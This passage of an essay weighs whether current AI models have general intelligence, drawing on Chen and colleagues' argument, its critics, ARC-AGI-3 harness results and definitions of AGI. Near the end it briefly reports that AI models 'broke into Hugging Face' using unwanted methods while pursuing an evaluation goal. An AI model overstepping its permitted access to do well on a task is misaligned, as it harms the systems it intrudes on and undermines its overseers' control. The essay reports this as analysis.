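None of these executives offered an argument that anyone could check step by step. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, did. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and they spent a year discussing the question. Their reasoning, as Johnson of the University of California San Diego and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describe it, runs roughly as follows:

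1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. People have general intelligence, yet no person is free of error or good at everything. A machine therefore doesn't need to be either. Nor does it have to outdo people or think in the way they do.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No one test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and the same should apply to machines.
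4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.
5. The best language models have reached the first two tiers, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
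6. So, by the standards we apply to one another, these models have general intelligence.

Evidence for the lowest tier came in March 2025, when judges in a Turing test took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

The third step is an *inference to the best explanation*. We see intelligent behaviour and conclude that intelligence produced it, because nothing else would explain it as well. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected at *Daily Nous* that such an inference has to use everything we know. An enormous table of stored answers could in principle reply correctly to any question without being intelligent. We know that a person doesn't work like that, but we have to consider whether a machine does.

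Suppose, for illustration, that any person or model that understands a subject has a 90% chance of passing an exam in it. A person who doesn't understand the subject might pass 1% of the time, but a model that doesn't understand it and has absorbed thousands of similar exams might pass 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the person and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the model. Drawing different conclusions from the same result is therefore not mere prejudice.

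Maudlin's objection was strong against the February exam results, but new discoveries have weakened it. No training text contained a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, so a model cannot have looked one up. His remaining claim, that the right output would not be intelligence however the machine arrived at it, is close to Searle's position.

### Objections the essay answers too quickly

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at *Daily Nous*, noticed that the definition had shifted. Chen and colleagues begin with what humans can do, but call it bias when critics include human tasks that involve movement. Leaving movement out is reasonable, but the claim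 is then about a narrower kind of ability.

Others object that models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept this and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The comparison shows how something could be intelligent without setting its own goals, but it is less convincing for general intelligence, which may include recognizing new goals in unfamiliar situations, as the commenter Will Conner argued.

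Models also need far more examples to learn than a child does. The essay answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but anyone hiring for a job that keeps changing would want the faster learner.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the essay by Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. This is a serious problem for anyone using the essay to support Huang or Brockman. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence in the everyday sense but could not do most adults' jobs. Chen and colleagues could be right that AI has general intelligence in that sense even if OpenAI was still far from the AGI described in its charter.

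### The reply, and what has happened since

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* that high benchmark scores do not show general intelligence. A benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train their models on similar material. Even when a model gives the same answers as people, it may have reached them differently. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was limited, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

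They also argue that Chen and colleagues succeed only by weakening the term. In their account, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and later definitions replaced this with test scores or economic value. This history is broadly right, but it doesn't support their other objection, that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's definition also depends on behaviour and not on how a machine works internally.

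Parts of the reply quickly became outdated. It treated AI's mathematical results as isolated successes that recombined known techniques and sometimes involved problems that had stayed open because few people cared about them. Lack of interest cannot explain why the Navier-Stokes problem had stayed open. The reply also said that models struggled with long tasks, but by July the best models were completing many software tasks that take a person more than a day.

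Its point about reliability has held up better. Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole workflow. Even the best model fails to match a professional on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that models could not cope with unfamiliar situations, and for several months strong evidence supported this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* tested two leading models on simple puzzle games they had never seen. The models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They were at least as advanced as the ones Chen and colleagues had called generally intelligent, but they failed almost completely at games that ordinary people could solve.

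### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation that builds tests of how well machines learn new things. In its test ARC-AGI-3, a player enters a small game made of coloured squares and gets no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that needs more actions than that loses points. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

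ARC Prize published Astra's result in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On a set of unpublished games, the same model scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves.

Models like Astra reason privately before each move. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after each move, and Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept the reasoning and condensed it when the record grew too long.

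OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra confirmed that the harness mattered a great deal.

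ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. When its earlier reasoning was kept, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning evidently helped much more than reasoning for longer.

The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, because the human players remembered what they had tried and OpenAI's customers use its models with this kind of memory switched on. The standard harness is meant to compare models from different companies on equal terms. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, but it would then be working under a handicap the human players did not have.

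Strands Agents, an open-source software project, reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The project's developers were promoting their own software, but if the result is right, a near-perfect score did not require Astra.

Whether Astra is AGI depends on what counts as Astra. The model gets a perfect score with its memory intact, but 62.7% with only its own notes. Both versions pass if the standard is average human performance, which is also reasonable, because 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person. However, the two figures come from different sets of games.

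ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It called Astra a step change but not AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. It had given the same warning when it launched the test, before any model did well. ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people; Astra used fewer than the human median on 96% of levels. Its assessment is more credible because it reported this error as well as its earlier warning.

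### Three definitions, three verdicts

An excellent score on one test leaves most of general intelligence unexamined. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which organises the field's main conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

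Many of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Others involve physical tasks, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

The society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem within days of Brockman's statement, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra only put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

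Even with agreement about every score, the verdict depends on the definition:

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: the breadth and depth of an individual person | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, near-perfect play in unfamiliar games, strong results in science and programming | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, about 21% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
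| *A Definition of AGI*: a well-educated adult's level in ten mental abilities | No published score; GPT-5 reached 57% | Probably not |

The first verdict is fairly secure, because Chen and colleagues set a standard that earlier models had already met. The second is also fairly secure, because Astra matches a professional on only about a fifth of the freelance projects, and those projects leave out manual work, which the charter's wording does not exclude.

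The third is less certain because GPT-5 is more than a year old. *A Definition of AGI* found critical weaknesses in long-term memory. It gives each of the ten abilities a weight of 10%, so a model that scored zero on storing new memories could reach at most 90%. Astra would need to have largely solved that problem to qualify.

OpenAI's president therefore announced the AGI era with a model that doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's own charter.

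### Moving the standard

People who announce AGI tend to choose easy standards. Huang's standard is the clearest example. Brockman's appeal to "most people's AGI threshold" has a subtler problem, because it makes arrival depend on public opinion, which a company can influence by announcing that AGI has arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, also uses a looser definition than the critics do.

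Critics are often accused of the reverse, which is to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. This habit is called the *AI effect*, and Larry Tesler described it when he remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. For example, the Turing test was for decades the best-known standard for machine intelligence, but now that models pass it, Seth calls it "a test of human gullibility".

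He has a point, though, because it is reasonable to drop a test if a machine can pass it without the ability it was meant to detect. In 2014 a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, was reported to have passed the Turing test by exploiting inexperienced judges.

Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Most adults can do some of them, such as laughing at the right moments in a film. But the list also includes writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester complained, with some justification, that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

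In Marcus's defence, he and Brundage wrote the list for a bet about the end of 2027, and they said in advance that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The list is a very demanding test for Astra, but Marcus did not make it harder after seeing what Astra could do. He would have to change his mind if a machine passed, whereas Huang's statement names no result that would show it to be wrong.

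### What is still missing

Critics most often say that current systems cannot learn on the job. A model's connections normally stay the same once training ends. *Continual learning* would let the model keep improving through its own experience. *The Week* reports that Nick Bostrom compares today's AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". In July, the University of Sydney (2026) also cited the inability to learn on the job as a reason to reject Altman's claim.

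Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a machine's memories are in its connections or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to what its user needs. He says writing things down has worked far better than people expected two years ago. Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him, because Astra worked out the rules of new games and recorded them in a compact notation of its own. But its best score was more than a third lower when it had only its notes to rely on.

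The essay *Continual Learning* argues that a learner must draw general lessons from its experiences as well as store them. Brockman said, for example, that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions over the past year to teach its models the company's way of doing things, and that some of those instructions now make Astra perform worse. A file of notes can preserve bad or outdated advice as well as good advice, so there must also be a way to detect when advice no longer applies.

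Critics also point to AI models' lack of independent goals, which has changed less than the summer's incidents might suggest. The models that broke into Hugging Face chose their own methods, including ones nobody wanted, but people gave them the aim of doing well on the evaluation.

Reliability on simple tasks is improving but still uneven. Walsh said he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Around the time of Astra's launch, Halperin asked the previous model, GPT-5.6, to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

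Learning on the job would be fairly easy to test. Someone could keep a model in the same job for a month, without retraining it, and compare its mistakes in the last week with those in the first. Neither the games in ARC-AGI-3 nor the office tests that OpenAI reported for Astra measure this.
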